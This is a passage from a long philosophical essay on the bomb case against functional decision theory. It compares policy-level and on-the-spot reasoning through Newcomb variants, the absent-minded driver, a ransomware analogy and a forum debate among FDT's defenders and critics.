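In July 2026, the decision theorist Stuart Armstrong gave a different argument about the note. He distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A straight predictor forecasts what will happen and does not visibly change the situation in response. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never occur. In the original Newcomb's problem the predictor is straight, because the agent can't see whether it has put the million in the opaque box. In transparent Newcomb the predictor is counterfactual, because it forecasts what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, and if it expects the agent to take both, the agent doesn't see them full.

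According to Armstrong, a straight predictor can't leave an informative note about the bomb. The real agent will read the note, so the simulated agent has to read the same one, and the predictor must write it before running the simulation. But the predictor decides whether to plant the bomb only after seeing the simulation's result, so the agent can't learn that decision from the note.

To leave an informative note, the predictor has to simulate a situation that it may not create. In Armstrong's example, it predicts how the agent would respond to the note. If she would take Right, it leaves the note and the bomb, and otherwise it leaves neither. An agent who would take Right therefore finds herself in the simulated situation, while one who would take Left almost never does.

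The same reasoning applies to the open boxes, even without a note. The agent can see whether Left holds a bomb, and whether it does depends on the forecast. The predictor therefore has to show the simulated agent what is in Left before deciding what the real Left will contain. Deleting the note, as some participants in the debate suggest, doesn't remove the need for a counterfactual predictor.

Armstrong's argument does not establish which hypothetical situation the predictor considers. His example fits the bomb reading, but a predictor that simulates the agent in front of an empty box is also counterfactual. A predictor that tries each forecast in turn until it finds one that would come true is counterfactual too, since it may have to consider a situation that it then rejects.

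### Bomb*

The 2026 restatement of the case is called Bomb* to distinguish it from MacAskill's original. It stipulates that the predictor forecasts what the agent would choose "when faced with exactly this situation", meaning when the agent sees a bomb in Left.

Every policy includes a response to a bomb, so every forecast is now either right or wrong. A Right-taker no longer makes both forecasts come true. If she finds Left empty, the predictor was wrong about her, even though it forecast Left and she takes Left. SpiteBot can't defeat the predictor either. It would take Left if it saw a bomb, so the predictor correctly forecasts Left and leaves the box empty. SpiteBot then takes Right, which in this version means hours of cleaning up glitter, but the forecast is still correct because it was about SpiteBot's response to a bomb.

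Comparing forecasts with choices is therefore not enough to check the error rate. Suppose a thousand people find Left empty and take it, as the predictor forecast. Its record looks perfect, but if all of them would have taken Right on seeing a bomb, it was wrong every time. An investigator could discover this only by putting bombs in front of them or by examining how they make decisions. The agent in Bomb* is thus told to assume an error rate that a record of past choices would not be enough to support. The defender who complained about trigger-happy predictors is content to assume the predictor's accuracy in this way.

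The dispute over FDT depends on the bomb reading. On the empty-box reading, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend that an agent who sees a bomb take Right, so there is no dispute. On the actual-choice reading, FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor chooses between two forecasts, either of which would come true if made, and MacAskill's description doesn't specify this.

MacAskill probably had the bomb reading in mind. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he explains that if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation. For an agent looking at a bomb, this follows only if the simulated agent was looking at one too. The bomb reading also provides what the defenders' frequency argument needs. From here on, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and it is wrong about each kind of agent with probability e.

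## Why the best plan and the best choice on the spot come apart

Planning ahead and deciding on the spot usually lead to the same act. A woman who plans in the morning to take an umbrella if it rains at noon will still want the umbrella when it rains. In the bomb case, however, the plan with the best expected outcome requires an act that is far worse for the agent than the alternative once she has seen the bomb. This can happen because her chance of finding a bomb depends on what she would do if she found one.

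### When planning and deciding agree

Suppose an agent will observe something and then act. Let P(s) be the chance that she observes s, and let u(s, a) be the expected utility of act a once she has observed s. A policy prescribes an act for each s, and its value before she observes anything is

value of the policy = sum over all s of P(s) × u(s, act prescribed at s)

If P(s) is the same for every policy, the act prescribed at s affects only one term of the sum, so the agent can maximize each term separately. When P(s) is above zero, its size doesn't affect which act is best at s. The best policy therefore prescribes the act with the highest u(s, a), which is also the act she would choose after observing s. When P(s) is zero, the policy can prescribe any act at s without losing value.

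The bomb case would be this simple if a coin toss decided whether Left contained a bomb. Half of all agents would find a bomb, whatever their policies. The expected cost would be D/2 for a Left-taker and $50 for a Right-taker, so an agent planning ahead would choose Right for the same reason as an agent looking at the bomb.

With the predictor, the chance of a bomb is e for a Left-taker and 1 − e for a Right-taker. The agent's response to a bomb now affects both the probability of seeing one and the loss if there is one. Taking Right reduces the loss if there is a bomb, but an agent who would take Right is far more likely to find one. Picking the best act for each observation separately therefore no longer guarantees the best policy.

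Planning and deciding can agree even when the chances depend partly on the policy, as they often do. A driver who takes the coast road may be more likely to meet a traffic jam, but her plan for dealing with a jam is still the one she would choose when stuck in it, because her response doesn't affect whether there is a jam. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite the well-known general result that if an agent has perfect recall, meaning that she remembers everything she has seen and done, a plan that is best at the outset remains best at every point she reaches. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a short post about updateless decision theory (UDT), accordingly describes ordinary expected utility maximisation as UDT restricted to single-player games with perfect recall.

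The formula also assumes that u(s, a) does not depend on what the policy prescribes for other observations. This fails in the coin-toss example that explains why Wei Dai revised UDT. The chance of heads is one half for every policy, but what the agent receives after heads depends on how she would have responded to tails.

### What a Left-taker gains and loses

An agent who switches from the Right-taker's policy to the Left-taker's will find a bomb less often, but will do worse when she finds one. Her chance of finding a bomb falls from 1 − e to e, a drop of 1 − 2e. A Right-taker pays $100 each time she finds one, so the drop is worth (1 − 2e) × $100. With probability e the agent still finds a bomb, and she then loses D where she would have lost $100. That costs her e × (D − 100). Her net gain in dollars is

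(1 − 2e) × 100 − e × (D − 100) = 100 − 200e − eD + 100e = (1 − e) × 100 − eD

This is the Right-taker's expected cost minus the Left-taker's, as it should be.

In the version with a $1,000 fine and a 1 percent error rate, the agent gains $98 on average by seeing the fine less often and loses $9 by choosing worse when it does see it. The net gain of $89 is the difference between the average losses of $99 and $10.

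A CDT agent who has seen the bomb is certain it is there, so she counts the full loss D without multiplying it by e. For her, Left is worse than Right by D − $100, which is $900 in the fine version. The $98 gain comes from all the occasions on which a Left-taker finds an empty box, so she leaves it out now that she has seen the bomb. An EDT agent makes the same calculation.

If e is one half, the predictor is only guessing, so the chance of a bomb is the same for every policy, and planning ahead and deciding on the spot both favour Right. With the fine, the two disagree only when the error rate is below 1 in 11. Between 1 in 11 and one half, Left-takers still see the fine less often than Right-takers, but the difference is too small to make up for the $1,000 they pay when they see it.

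### The sandwich objection

In a comment on a draft of MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski told him that FDT does best by expected utility according to the prior. MacAskill replies in the essay with an example. His prior was that he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus sandwiches, but he has since tasted both and found evidence that he prefers hummus. He argues that avocado has the higher expected utility by the prior, and that FDT as he understands it would recommend avocado, but that he should obviously choose hummus.

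Demski answers that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. Suppose the prior gives an 80 percent chance that MacAskill will prefer avocado, and that he gets 10 units of utility from the sandwich he prefers and 6 from the other. Always eating avocado has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6, or 9.2. Always eating hummus has 6.8, and eating whichever he turns out to prefer has 10. His policy doesn't affect which sandwich he will prefer, so the best policy judged by the prior has him eat hummus if he learns that he prefers it.

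This answers the objection as MacAskill states it. Under the FDT formula, he also asks what his decision function should return for the input "I prefer hummus". If he had preferred avocado, the function would have received a different input, so its output for "I prefer hummus" would have made no difference.

The objection shows that "expected utility according to the prior" is a bad standard for single acts, since by that standard he should eat avocado whatever he has tasted. A defender has to apply it to policies or to responses to particular observations. MacAskill finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this standard in their paper. Demski explains that they concentrated on cases of logical uncertainty, where the prior expectation becomes unclear.

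In the sandwich example, the exact prior doesn't matter. Whether the chance of preferring hummus was 20 percent or 1 percent, the best policy is the same, and it is also the best choice given the evidence. In the fine version, the best policy changes when the error rate passes 1 in 11. An FDT agent who can see the fine therefore has to consider the error rate before she acts, even though she learns nothing more from it about what is in the box. MacAskill can still ask why she should, and the sandwich example can't answer him, because there the prior and the evidence support the same choice.

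### A tree in which one choice appears twice

Game theorists draw problems like this as trees. Each point at which the agent chooses is a node, and the nodes she can't tell apart form an information set. Her policy must have her do the same thing at every node in an information set, since she won't know which one she has reached.

The tree for the bomb case begins with the predictor's model of the agent responding to the sight of a bomb. Chance then determines whether the predictor reads that response correctly. If the predictor forecasts Right, it plants the bomb, and the real agent reaches a node where she must respond to seeing it. If the predictor forecasts Left, she reaches a different node, where the Left box is empty and she takes it. The model's response to the bomb and the real agent's response to it come from the same policy, so they belong to one information set.

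The following table gives the expected costs in the fine version if those two responses could differ.

| | Real agent takes Left when she sees the fine | Real agent takes Right when she sees the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Model takes Left | $10 | $1 |
| Model takes Right | $990 | $99 |

If the responses have to match, the only possible costs are $10 and $99. The FDT agent compares these two and chooses Left. The CDT agent in the room regards the model's response as settled. She compares the costs of Left and Right given that response, and Right costs a tenth as much whichever response it was, so she chooses Right. The cheapest result, $1, would go to an agent who takes Right but whose model takes Left. The case excludes such agents by stipulating that the predictor is 99 percent accurate about what each agent does on seeing the fine.

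The table also shows that the sizes of the gain and the loss depend on the order of the two changes. Going from $99 to $1 and then to $10 gives a gain of $98 and a loss of $9. Going from $99 to $990 and then to $10 gives a loss of $891 and a gain of $980. The net gain is $89 in either order.

In 1965, Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard called subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be best from every point onward, including points the agent is unlikely to reach. Game theorists use it to rule out empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out if the time came. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski describes UDT for a single player as "throwing out the requirement of subgame-optimality". The FDT agent's plan is best from the start of the tree, while the CDT agent also requires a plan to be best from the moment she sees the bomb.

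This description is roughly right, but it doesn't quite fit the textbook definition, which says that a subgame cannot begin at a node that shares an information set with any other node. If the agent in the room can't tell whether she is the predictor's model, no subgame begins there, and subgame perfection doesn't restrict what she does with the bomb. If she can tell, a subgame does begin there, but her policy can then treat the two situations differently. The best plan is for the model to take Left and the real agent to take Right. The best plan is therefore subgame perfect in both cases. The conflict arises only for an agent who knows that she is in the room and whose act must still match her model's, a requirement that an ordinary game tree cannot impose.

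Where the tree begins also matters. Demski points out that starting the problem in the room, with two boxes whose contents the agent knows, would make no difference to CDT and EDT agents. For an FDT agent it would be a completely different problem, because without the predictor she has no reason to take Left. Demski therefore wants every decision problem to specify how agents are put into it, and would score agents on how they do under that arrangement as a whole.

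### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein devised a well-known problem in which the same choice also comes up twice. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second takes him home, for a payoff of 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. He is absent-minded and won't remember passing the first exit, so when he comes to an exit he can't tell which one it is.

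Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. His expected payoff is then

4p(1 − p) + p²

The best value of p is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. But when he reaches an exit, he may want to change his plan. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he gives himself a 3/5 chance of being at the first. If he holds that estimate fixed and chooses a new p for the rest of the journey, the best value is 1/3. The best value changes even though he wants the same things as before and has learned nothing, since he always knew he would come to an exit.

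In both problems, the quantity the agent chooses appears twice in a product. The driver gets home only if he continues at one exit and leaves at the next. The agent in the bomb case burns only if the predictor forecasts Right and she then takes Left. Piccione and Rubinstein show that if no path through the tree visits the same information set twice, the expected payoff is a sum over the acts available there, each weighted by its probability. The agent can then pick the best act. This method can fail when a path visits the same set twice.

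Piccione and Rubinstein also offer a way to reconcile the driver's choice at an exit with his plan. He can treat that choice as separate from the one at the other exit, and assume that he will follow the plan there whatever he does now. Leaving then gives him 4 with probability 2/5, for an average of 8/5. Continuing gives him an average of 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, which also averages 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the same is true of every optimal plan in problems of this kind, but they are not sure that this is the right way to reason. Aumann, Hart and Perry are less hesitant in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). They agree that the considerations differ between planning and acting, but deny that there is any paradox.

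The driver's problem resembles the bomb case because what he would do at an exit affects his chance of being at the second one. Piccione and Rubinstein note that Leonard Savage's classic theory of decision assumes that the possible states of the world are independent of the agent's acts, and "being at the second intersection" is not. "Left holds a bomb" isn't independent of the agent's acts either when a predictor decides whether to plant the bomb. But the driver doesn't know which exit he has reached, while MacAskill's agent is supposed to know that she is in the room with a real bomb. The same reconciliation could work for her only if she were less sure of that.

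### CDT for an agent who may be the prediction

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study agents who are unsure whether they are real or simulated. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks there is an even chance that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

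To generalise this, the agent needs a rule for deciding how likely she is to be in each position. One such rule, generalised thirding, makes the probability of being in a position proportional to how often, on average, the agent's policy would put somebody there. Cooper and colleagues extend the rule to predictors that don't literally run simulations. They prove that CDT with these beliefs always permits the policy that is best ex ante, as long as the prediction changes smoothly with the agent's policy. "Permits" here means that an agent who expects to follow the policy has no reason to depart from it on any one occasion.

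The main model allows the agent only one possible observation, whereas the agent in the bomb case may see either a bomb or an empty box. An appendix extends the result to several observations. The smoothness condition also holds, because if the agent takes Left on seeing a bomb with probability p, the predictor forecasts Left with probability e + (1 − 2e)p, which is linear in p. So the theorem applies to the bomb case, and CDT with these beliefs permits the Left-taker's policy.

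Suppose the predictor has an error rate of 1 percent and a Left-taker sees the fine. The predictor always consults her model, but the real agent sees the fine only once in a hundred times, so she is about 99 percent sure that she is the model. If she is, the real agent's expected cost is $10 if she takes Left and $990 if she takes Right, since the real agent will take Left either way. If she is the real agent, taking Left costs $900 more than taking Right. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities makes Left better by about $961, so she keeps to her policy.

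But a Right-taker also has no reason to change. She sees the fine nearly every time, so she thinks it about equally likely that she is the model or the real agent. Switching to Left would save the real agent $98 on average if she is the model, but would cost $900 if she is the real agent. So she stays with Right, even though her policy costs $99 on average and the Left-taker's costs only $10.

Among policies that take Left whenever it is empty, even the worst passes the test. Under that policy, the agent takes Left about 45 percent of the time when she sees the fine, and her average cost is about $277. At the exact frequency that maximizes her average cost, she finds both acts equally good, so she has no reason to change.

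These results follow from a theorem by Cooper and colleagues, which says that CDT with these beliefs permits a policy exactly when the slope of ex ante expected utility from that policy towards every act is zero or downward. That condition holds at the highest peak, but also at lower peaks and at the bottom of a smooth valley, where the slope is zero. So CDT with these beliefs permits the Left-taker's policy in the bomb case but doesn't require it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves a similar equivalence for problems like the absent-minded driver's, and shows that finding the best of the permitted policies can be computationally very hard.

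The theorem would not apply to a predictor that forecast whichever act was more likely, because its forecast would jump when p passed one half. Cooper and colleagues prove that when such jumps are possible, no reasonable theory about where the agent might be can make CDT permit the best policy in every case.

In the bomb case, the more serious limitation concerns the agent's beliefs and values. If she is certain that she is the real agent, as MacAskill's appeal to Guaranteed Payoffs requires, she gives no chance to being the model, and CDT recommends Right. Even if she is unsure, CDT recommends Left only if she cares about what happens to the real agent when she herself is the model. Wei Dai describes a selfish agent who does not. She reasons that if she is in a simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her,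 so she should take Right. Dai points out that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". He thinks humans plausibly have such values, and regards this as a version of MacAskill's objection that works.

### A ransom demand

Stuart Armstrong compares the bomb case to a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's files and demand $100 to restore them. The company can pay, or refuse and suffer a much larger loss. Refusal is also bad for the criminal, who has wasted an attack and may attract the police. So the criminal attacks only after predicting that the company would pay.

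The criminal corresponds to the predictor, the encrypted files to the bomb, and paying the ransom to taking Right. Armstrong adds only a motive for the criminal to leave refusers alone. The criminal almost always attacks a company that would pay, but attacks one that would refuse only after misjudging it. Refusing hurts the company only when the criminal makes that mistake, and Armstrong accepts the loss because the same policy does better in every other case.

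If the criminal moves first and can't read the company's policy, the subgame-perfect plan is instead to pay. Once the files are encrypted, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a company whose plan is best from every point onward will pay. The criminal can work this out and attacks. A threat to refuse would be empty in Selten's sense. Armstrong's criminal, however, can predict what the company will actually do, so a company that would refuse is protected even though refusing would hurt it.

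The comparison makes the Left-taker's policy look much less strange, but some of its appeal may come from features that the bomb case lacks. A real company that refuses to pay can discourage other criminals, and its refusal makes ransomware less profitable in general. MacAskill's agent has neither reason to take Left. A closer parallel would be a company that is about to shut down and faces the last criminal on earth, where nobody else would learn that it refused. Anyone who would still refuse is relying on the policy comparison alone.

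The parallel also depends on the criminal choosing victims by how they would respond. Some attackers encrypt every computer they can reach, whether or not the owner would pay. A company's willingness to pay then doesn't affect its chance of being attacked. If nothing else is at stake, a company that values its files at more than $100 should plan to pay, and will still want to when the demand arrives.

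## The argument from bad luck, premise by premise

FDT's defenders accept that a Left-taker who finds a bomb in the box burns to death, but they say she was unlucky. On their view, her death no more shows that she chose badly than a plane crash shows that the passengers were foolish to board.

The comparison comes from the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Abram Demski likens MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who had a trillion trillion chances to one of winning, lost, and now says that the bet doesn't look so rational. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the same research institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, likens it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. We should judge the passengers, Vaniver says, by the uncertainty they faced when they decided to get on. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

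1. We should judge a decision by the odds when the agent made it, not by how it turned out.
2. In the bomb case, the relevant odds are those that held before the agent saw what was in the box.
3. Those odds are the ones in the description of the case, where the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times.
4. By those odds the Left-taker has the better policy, so if she burns, she was unlucky and not irrational.

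### Good decisions that turn out badly

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a good decision can turn out badly. CDT, EDT and FDT all tell an agent to maximise an average over possible outcomes, and an act with the best average can still have a bad result. Suppose a bet pays an agent $2 if a fair coin lands heads and costs her $1 if it lands tails. She gains 50 cents on average, so she should accept, even though she will lose half the time. One commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that decision theory needs some notion of "what you knew at the time", because we want to say that a person who loses a favourable bet acted rationally. MacAskill accepts this and regards expected utility as the right tool for an uncertain agent.

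Nate Soares gives a more striking example in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must choose "low", "middle" or "high" without knowing which of three equally likely games she is playing. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowball | $5 | $4 | $0 |
| Highball | $0 | $4 | $5 |
| Extremeball | $5 | $4 | $5 |
| Average | $3.33 | $4 | $3.33 |

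She should choose "middle", although it isn't the best move in any game and is the worst in extremeball. If the game turns out to be extremeball, it would be unfair to tell her that she picked the worst option.

Soares adds that if he knew which game he was playing, he would choose the best move for that game. Said Achmiz, a critic of FDT who argued with several defenders in the same thread, replies that the agent in the bomb case does know which game she is playing, because she can see the bomb. MacAskill has her decide in front of the open boxes, where the probability of a bomb is 1. By those odds, taking Left is a terrible decision, and judging it so requires no hindsight. The defenders therefore need a separate reason for going back to the odds that held before she looked.

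### The gambler cannot take back the bet

Achmiz would find FDT's advice to take Left perfectly reasonable if the boxes were closed and the agent learned what was in Left only after choosing it. But the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right and live, whereas the gambler can't withdraw his bet once the dice have fallen, and the passenger can't leave the plane once it is going down.

A closer parallel would be a passenger at the gate who sees that the plane's engine is on fire and can change flights for $100. She would be foolish to board on the grounds that planes hardly ever crash, because the safety record was a good guide to her risk only until she saw the fire.

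The cases of the gambler and the passenger also don't show which odds matter, because two principles explain our judgement of them equally well. We could judge an agent by the odds at her last chance to act, or by the odds before she made her observation. Both principles lead to the same judgement in every case where she learns nothing important until it is too late to act.

| Case | What the agent knows at her last chance to act | Best choice by those odds | Best choice by the earlier odds |
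|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | The bet is hugely favourable | Bet | Bet |
| Passenger | Planes rarely crash | Board | Board |
| Soares's games | Each game is equally likely | Middle | Middle |
| Bomb | Left holds a bomb | Right | Left |

So a person can agree with Demski about the gambler and with Vaniver about the passenger and still take Right when she sees the bomb, but she has to give up blaming people for things they had no way of knowing.

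The Left-taker's bad luck does not show that she was rational. She burned only because the predictor misread her, which everyone would count as bad luck, and she then took the box. A driver whose brakes fail is also unlucky, but if he has time to steer away from a wall and doesn't, the brake failure only partly explains the crash.

### Why the right to withdraw is expensive

Achmiz suggests following FDT in general, but taking Right if the predictor has mistakenly put a bomb in Left. An agent with this policy would never burn, and Achmiz thinks she would do well in every one of the trillion trillion cases.

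She would on the empty-box reading, where her response to a bomb doesn't affect her chance of finding one. But when the predictor forecasts that response, an agent with this policy is a Right-taker and pays $100 almost every time, as another participant in the thread points out to Achmiz. A third says the Left-taker keeps the $100 only because she is prepared to go knowingly to her death if the predictor misreads her.

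This is the defenders' main answer to the disanalogy. An ordinary passenger's readiness to walk away from a burning plane doesn't make fires more common, but the agent's readiness to walk away from a bomb does make bombs more common, because the predictor detects it.

One could change the plane analogy to include this. Suppose a saboteur can predict how passengers would react to a burning engine, and sets fire to the engine only if he expects the passenger to pay $100 to change flights. Passengers who would pay see a fire at nearly every gate, while those who would board anyway almost never see one, but die on the rare occasions when the saboteur misjudges them. Some people will say that a passenger of the second kind should board even when she can see that the plane is burning. The right choice was obvious for Vaniver's passengers, but it isn't obvious for her. With the features that the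 defenders need, the analogy is about as controversial as the bomb case.

Heighn has trouble keeping to his position here. He maintains throughout that Left is the correct decision, but when Achmiz asks what he would do if he actually faced the bomb, Heighn says he would take Right. He reasons that the bomb is there because the predictor's model of him took Right, so he will too, as a logical consequence and not really as a decision. Achmiz replies that in that case they agree.

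Heighn is right that the bomb is evidence about the agent. In the version with a $1,000 fine and a 1 percent error rate, suppose half of all agents are Left-takers and half are Right-takers. Then 99 percent of the agents who see the fine are Right-takers. So an agent who sees the fine and isn't sure which kind she is should conclude that she will probably take Right. At MacAskill's error rate, she could be almost certain.

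But this only predicts what she will do and gives her no reason to do it. It doesn't help the defence either. An agent who would take Right on seeing a bomb is a Right-taker, however she explains it, so the predictor will expect her to take Right and she will pay the fee. A defender who wants to credit the agent with the Left-taker's savings has to say that the agent would take Left even when she sees the bomb there.

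### A bet that the loser can refuse to pay

Vaniver has a better example than the plane, because in this one the loser can still back out. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin, putting up $2 against her $1. If she wins, the predictor pays her the $2 only if it predicted that she would have paid her $1 after losing. If she loses, nobody can make her pay, and her choice won't affect the rest of her life. She calls heads, and the coin lands tails.

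If she follows Guaranteed Payoffs, she refuses to pay, because she knows how the coin landed and keeping $1 is better than handing it over. But the predictor will have foreseen this, so an agent like her would have collected nothing if the coin had landed heads.

Let e be the predictor's error rate. An agent who pays her losses collects $2 after a win unless the predictor misjudges her, and loses $1 whenever the coin goes against her. Her average gain in dollars is

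½ × (1 − e) × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ − e

An agent who refuses to pay collects only if she wins and the predictor mistakes her for someone who would have paid. Her average gain is

½ × e × 2 = e

Paying is the better policy if e is less than 1/4. With a nearly perfect predictor, an agent who pays gains about 50 cents per bet, while one who refuses gains almost nothing.

This case is more useful to the defenders than those of the gambler or the passenger, because here the two principles conflict. At her last chance to act, the agent knows that she has lost, and by those odds she should keep her dollar, but by the odds before the toss she should be someone who pays. Nobody burns in this case. The agent also loses half the time, so nobody can complain that the example depends on an absurdly small probability.

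In the coin bet, the agent's willingness to pay affects only what she would have received after heads, not how the coin lands. In the bomb case, her response to a bomb changes how likely she is to find one. But the two cases raise the same question about how to score her choice, because the benefit of paying $1 or taking Left lies in an outcome she now knows did not happen.

Many people will feel that the loser ought to pay, but that may be because she agreed to the bet, and a person can think she should keep her word even when it is bad for her. Suppose instead that she never agreed to anything. The predictor tosses a coin without asking her. After heads it gives $2 to anyone who would have handed over $1 after tails, and after tails it asks for the dollar. The average payoffs are the same as before, but it seems much less clear that she should pay a stranger because of a toss she knew nothing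 about. If so, some of the appeal of Vaniver's example comes from the ethics of keeping agreements.

In a 2026 online discussion, Vaniver offered the bet again as a case that Guaranteed Payoffs gets wrong. A critic of FDT replied that CDT has long been known to be able to leave a person with unfortunate dispositions. The critic accepted that people who pay do better on average, but not that paying is therefore the rational thing to do once the coin has landed tails.

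In the original comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Vaniver says that an FDT agent considers the effects of her decision everywhere, including in branches that didn't come about, while other agents consider only what the act causes. Vaniver concedes that this step "does need justification" and that the case for it has been less compelling than it should be. An FDT agent knows that the coin landed tails, and she is still trying to win the $2 for heads. The older word "updateless" had put Vaniver off for a while because it sounded like advice to ignore one's surroundings, which an FDT agent doesn't do.

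### How the agent got into the room

Even if the odds before she looked are the relevant ones, it still has to be shown that these are the odds MacAskill mentions. Demski infers this from MacAskill's choice to include an error rate.

Demski expects this to look like an unprincipled way of rejecting the example. He defends it with his general rule that every decision problem must specify its "construction", meaning how agents come to be in the problem.

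The rule has a point, because we can't tell which policy does better without knowing the procedure. If somebody put a bomb in every Left box, the room would look just as it does when the predictor has planted one, but the best policy would be to take Right.

But the rule does not fit the bomb case well. Demski asks for a way to "predictably put agents into that scenario", and MacAskill's predictor reliably puts Right-takers in front of a bomb but almost never Left-takers. A procedure that reliably put both kinds of agent there would have to plant the bomb whatever they were going to do, and then taking Right would be the better policy. Demski recognises that a construction can fail for agents who follow certain theories, and he thinks this can count in a theory's favour because its followers have made a bad situation impossible. He also calls his remarks about constructions hasty and suspects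 that much of the disagreement may depend on them.

A causal decision theorist can reject the rule, because how the agent came to be in the room matters to her only if it reveals something about the boxes that the agent can't already see. Demski's rule states clearly what ex ante scoring requires, but someone who rejects ex ante scoring has no independent reason to adopt the rule.

### Singling out a rare outcome

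A commenter in the same 2026 discussion defends FDT with another analogy. The commenter asks whether you should buy a $100 ticket that has one chance in a trillion trillion of winning $1 million if, without your knowing it, this is the one time you would win. Judged by that single outcome, buying the ticket looks brilliant, although its expected winnings are only 10^-18 dollars. The commenter thinks that MacAskill does the same thing in reverse by judging FDT on the one case in a trillion trillion where it does badly.

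Others in the discussion noticed that the weak point is the word "unbeknownst". The buyer doesn't know that her ticket will win, and if she did, she should buy it. The agent in the bomb case does know that there is a bomb in Left, so the lottery has the same defect as the gambler's bet.

The complaint about rarity also needs some care, because the situation MacAskill picked is rare only for Left-takers, the people who follow the theory he is criticising. In the fine version, half of all agents see the fine if Left-takers and Right-takers are equally common.

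Even a rare situation can be a counterexample. The critic in the 2026 discussion holds that a theory of rational choice has to give the right answer in every case, so one wrong answer refutes it, however rare the case. The commenter with the lottery ticket thinks that nobody should judge a theory by cases that no one would meet in a million lifetimes. The commenter's view is sensible if the question is which theory to follow for the best results, since a failure with a probability of 10^-24 adds almost nothing to the expected loss. But the rarity of the situation has no bearing on whether "take Left" is the right answer for someone looking at a bomb.

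### Whether the scene is real

Vladimir Nesov, another defender of FDT, denies that the reader has to accept the scene as MacAskill describes it. In his comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, he says the scene may be almost entirely unreal, "a figment of predictor's imagination", depending on the agent's policy. He grants that the bomb case is misleading for anyone who doesn't already think in terms of policies. Most readers naturally assume that the described events are happening, but people who work with UDT don't, so the two groups are considering different problems.

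Nesov's idea relies on a policy covering situations that never arise. A computer program might take a description of the world and return 0 or 1. Even if nobody ever gives it the input "green sky", someone could work out what it would return by studying the code. In the same way, there is a fact about what a Left-taker would do on seeing a bomb, even if she never sees one. The predictor uses that fact to decide what to put in the box. When MacAskill asks what the agent does in front of the bomb, Nesov takes him to be asking what her procedure returns for that input, whether or not the input ever occurs.

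Another commenter illustrates this with a program that plays a repeated game and always copies its opponent's last move. Somebody shows the program a record of 100 rounds in which it cheated every time while its opponent cooperated. The program could never have produced that record, so whoever supplied it was lying. The program still has a definite response to this impossible history. It cooperates, because the record shows its opponent cooperating in the last round.

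Achmiz, who finds most of this baffling, objects that a function nobody calls returns nothing, and that anything happening to him is real. Nesov seems to be right on the first point, since we can sensibly ask what a calculator would show for a sum nobody has entered. The second point is harder to dismiss, because MacAskill stipulates that the agent is in the room with the bomb. Since the error rate is above zero, this can happen even to a Left-taker, and we still have to ask what she should do then.

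Soares tries to answer the question by dividing the case in two. With a probability of 2 in a trillion trillion, the predictor is stumped and guesses at random, which gives the stated error rate because half of its guesses are wrong. Here, he says, everyone agrees that the agent should avoid the bomb. Otherwise the predictor is accurate. If someone tells Soares that the predictor is accurate and that he sees a bomb, he can make the story false by being a person who would take Left. This is like being told to assume that he will take a $5 bill, and then being asked to choose between $5 and $10. The assumption doesn't bind him, because it is about his own choice. He has to give one response for both parts, as with "middle" in his three games, so he gives the one that suits the far more probable part.

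This argument uses the probabilities that held before anyone looked in the box. An accurate predictor never shows a bomb to a Left-taker. If she sees one, the predictor was guessing, and the probability that it was accurate has fallen to zero. She is then in the part of the case where Soares says the best act is to avoid the bomb. He recommends Left only because he still gives nearly all the weight to the other part, where the predictor is accurate. So his argument vividly expresses the ex ante view, but it assumes that the earlier probabilities are the right ones to use.

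### How far back to go

If an agent should choose her policy from some point before she saw the bomb, we still need to know which point. Vaniver says that an FDT agent does well from the "natural" starting point, though not from every starting point, but doesn't say what makes one natural. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this problem for theories of this family, and it troubles him more than their violation of Guaranteed Payoffs, which he doesn't consider a decisive objection. These theories require an agent to follow the policy she would have chosen from some earlier state of knowledge, and it is unclear which state that should be. Should she go back to just before the latest observation, to her childhood, or to a time before she was born? Her beliefs as a child may have been foolish, and she might not want to be bound by a policy that seemed wise to her then.

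Carlsmith also observes that there may never have been a time when the agent knew what she is supposed to remember but not what she is supposed to forget. The bomb case could easily be like this. The predictor is long dead, and the agent may have first heard of it on entering the room, when the bomb was already in view. She would then never have known how the predictor works without also knowing that Left held a bomb, and the "odds before she looked" would describe a state of mind that no one was ever in.

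A defender can reply that the earlier standpoint is a device for calculating, and that the agent need never have actually occupied it. That seems fair, but it makes the choice of standpoint harder to justify. If the standpoint were a real moment of decision, like boarding a plane, we could include the facts the agent knew then, but since it isn't, someone has to decide which facts to include.

### A bomb from somebody else

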